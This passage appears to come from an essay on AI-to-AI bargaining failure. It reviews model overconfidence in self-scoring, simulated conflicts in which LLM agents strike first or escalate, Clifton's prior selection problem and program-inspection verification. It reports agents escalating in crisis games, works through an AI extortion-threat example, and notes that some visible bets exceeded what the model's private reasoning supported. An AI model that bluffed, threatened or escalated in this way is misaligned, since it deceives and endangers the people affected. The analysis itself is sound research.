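The estimates also did little to distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones. Given one of each by GPT-5.2-Codex, the reviewer would rate the correct one higher only about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Telling the reviewer to look for bugs before estimating lowered the estimates by up to 15 percentage points. For GPT-5.2-Codex, they fell about equally for correct and incorrect solutions, so the reviewer became better calibrated but no better at telling them apart.

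In preliminary experiments reported in *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026), models rebuilt computer programs and then scored their own work. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated theirs by 20 percentage points on average, and GPT-5.6 Sol also consistently overrated its work. Claude Opus 5 usually underrated its own, typically by more than 10 points. Part of this difference may come from Opus 5's average score of 96.8%, which left almost no room for overrating. On one program, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each estimated their score at around 70%, but their true scores were 7% and 14.5%.

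The same models are not always optimistic. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found that newer systems, including GPT-6 Astra, mostly overestimated how long tasks would take. A government that overestimated how long a war would last would also overestimate its costs and be more willing to settle.

Nobody appears to have repeated the debate experiment with 2026 models, and the coding results are a poor substitute. They measure how much a model overestimates its own work, but bargaining depends on overplacement, which is overestimating oneself relative to others. Models may make one error without the other, as people do.

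Overconfidence may also depend on how developers train a model. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), from the AI company Anthropic, reported that larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but less so when predicting whether they could answer unfamiliar kinds of questions. Prasad and Nguyen cite research suggesting that training models to give answers people prefer makes them more overconfident. If so, developers may be able to reduce overconfidence.

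### Simulated conflicts

Experiments with simulated conflicts let models use force, but they are not close tests of bargaining. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), agents chose in each period between attacking and doing nothing, and the game ended as soon as one attacked. In the basic version, wars came after an average of only 0.02 peaceful periods, so at least 98% of them must have begun in the first period. Letting the agents communicate barely changed this average, but it rose to 0.5 periods with more than two agents and to 1.7 when the game had a fixed end.

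These averages cover only the games that ended in war, so they do not show how common war was. In the basic version, some agents reasoned that they should strike first as a precaution, while others tried to sustain cooperation. Fear of being attacked first is a commitment problem, and it can lead to war even when both sides agree on the odds. The agents also had no disputed good to divide, so they could not prevent an attack by offering a larger share.

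*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier simulation that did include negotiation. Eight language-model agents each played a country in a 14-day crisis, choosing from 27 actions ranging from talks to starting a war. Every model tested escalated at first, and none de-escalated during a simulation. This could reflect overconfidence, but the models might also have escalated because they predicted that others would, or because they were trained on stories and histories in which crises end in war.

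A better test would let two models divide a prize or fight over it, with a known penalty for fighting. Researchers could record each model's estimate of its chances of winning before every offer, then check whether talks failed more often when the models disagreed more about those chances.

### Separately built systems with different priors

Two AI systems could fail to settle even if neither was generally overconfident. In *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*, Clifton (2020) argues that systems built by different developers may start with different beliefs, or priors, about each other's hidden information, which he calls the prior selection problem. Political scientists dispute whether rational people can have different priors, but he sees no reason to expect separately trained systems to have the same ones. A neural network's "beliefs" may be a complicated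 result of its training, and many starting beliefs could be reasonable.

In his example, one agent demands resources from another and threatens to harm it if it refuses. The target doesn't know whether the threatener can commit itself to carrying out the threat. Suppose the target would lose 2 by giving in and 10 if the threat were carried out. It should give in if it thinks the chance that the threatener is committed is above 0.2. A threatener that can commit will do so if it expects the target to give in.

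Suppose the target puts the chance at 0.1, but the threatener thinks the target puts it at 0.3. The threatener commits itself, the target refuses, and the threatener carries out the threat, which is the worst outcome for both. They would avoid this if they shared a prior and knew it. The threatener would not make the threat if both put the chance at 0.1. If both put it at 0.3, the target would give in, so the common prior would prevent the harm but also make the extortion work.

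AI systems may not correct such mistakes by watching each other. Clifton, in *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings*, points out that several models of another agent can fit the same observations. For example, an agent that has given in to ten small demands may be weak, or may think small demands aren't worth a fight. The two explanations predict the same behaviour until someone makes a large demand.

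### Whether developers could agree on priors

Developers could avoid the problem by building one system together, or by agreeing on the design of all their systems. Clifton also suggests the less ambitious step of agreeing on a way to set a common prior for the most dangerous disputes. The systems could not simply average their reported beliefs, because each would have a reason to lie. The target in the example would understate the chance that the threatener was committed.

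The developers could instead agree on a scoring rule and use the probability that scores best on the evidence both sides have seen. For instance, if 5 of 20 earlier threateners had turned out to be committed, 0.25 would give the best average Brier score. This works only if the developers also agree on which past threats are comparable, and a new kind of conflict may have few or none.

In the comments on *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*, Clifton argued that developers could coordinate on the details that matter for bargaining, so that each system could identify its opponent. A commenter replied that developers who could coordinate so closely might as well deploy a single system. On this view, the problem arises only when a system has too little information about its opponent. Still, rival companies or governments might accept a limited agreement on priors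 even if they would never build a system together. They would have to reach it before a dispute, though, when each could still hope that its own system's beliefs would bring it better terms.

### Whether systems could verify each other's information

AI systems might also be able to prove things to each other that governments can't. A system could let an opponent inspect its program, or a copy of itself, to show what it knows and what it has committed to do. DiGiovanni and Clifton's *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* studies agents that can read each other's programs and reveal private information only under certain conditions.

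This could solve the problem Japan faced in 1904, when revealing its plan for a surprise attack would have ruined the plan. Suppose two AI systems were in the same position. The first could promise to reveal its plan only if the second had already committed to divide the good according to the odds that would hold if the plan were still secret. If those odds were even, the first system would get half, which is better than the 0.40 it could expect from attacking, and the second system would also avoid a war. If the second system was sure its opponent had nothing important to reveal, it would expect to lose nothing by making the commitment.

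The second system would still have to check that the program it had inspected was the one its opponent was running, because the opponent could supply a fake. An inspection might also expose weaknesses unrelated to the dispute. Both risks would be greatest early on, before anyone had tested the verification methods.

Strong commitments could cause conflict. *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, a post last edited in July 2026, describes two AI systems that can bind themselves before they bargain. If one commits to taking no less than 50% of a resource and the other to no less than 70%, they can't settle, even if neither has private information about its strength. Each might commit because it wrongly expects the other to give way. They could avoid this by making their commitments conditional on each other's, but one might cut off communication so that the other gains nothing by committing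 first.

Verification also can't correct an honest mistake. If a system sincerely puts its chance of winning at 0.83, inspecting it would confirm only that it believes this. Rational opponents with a common prior could learn from each other's estimates and should agree after exchanging them. But when Prasad and Nguyen let identical copies see each other's estimates, average confidence rose from 63.5% to 74.2%. Some of those estimates may have been bluffs. In about 16% of the cases where a model's private reasoning included a number, its visible bet was higher than that reasoning supported.
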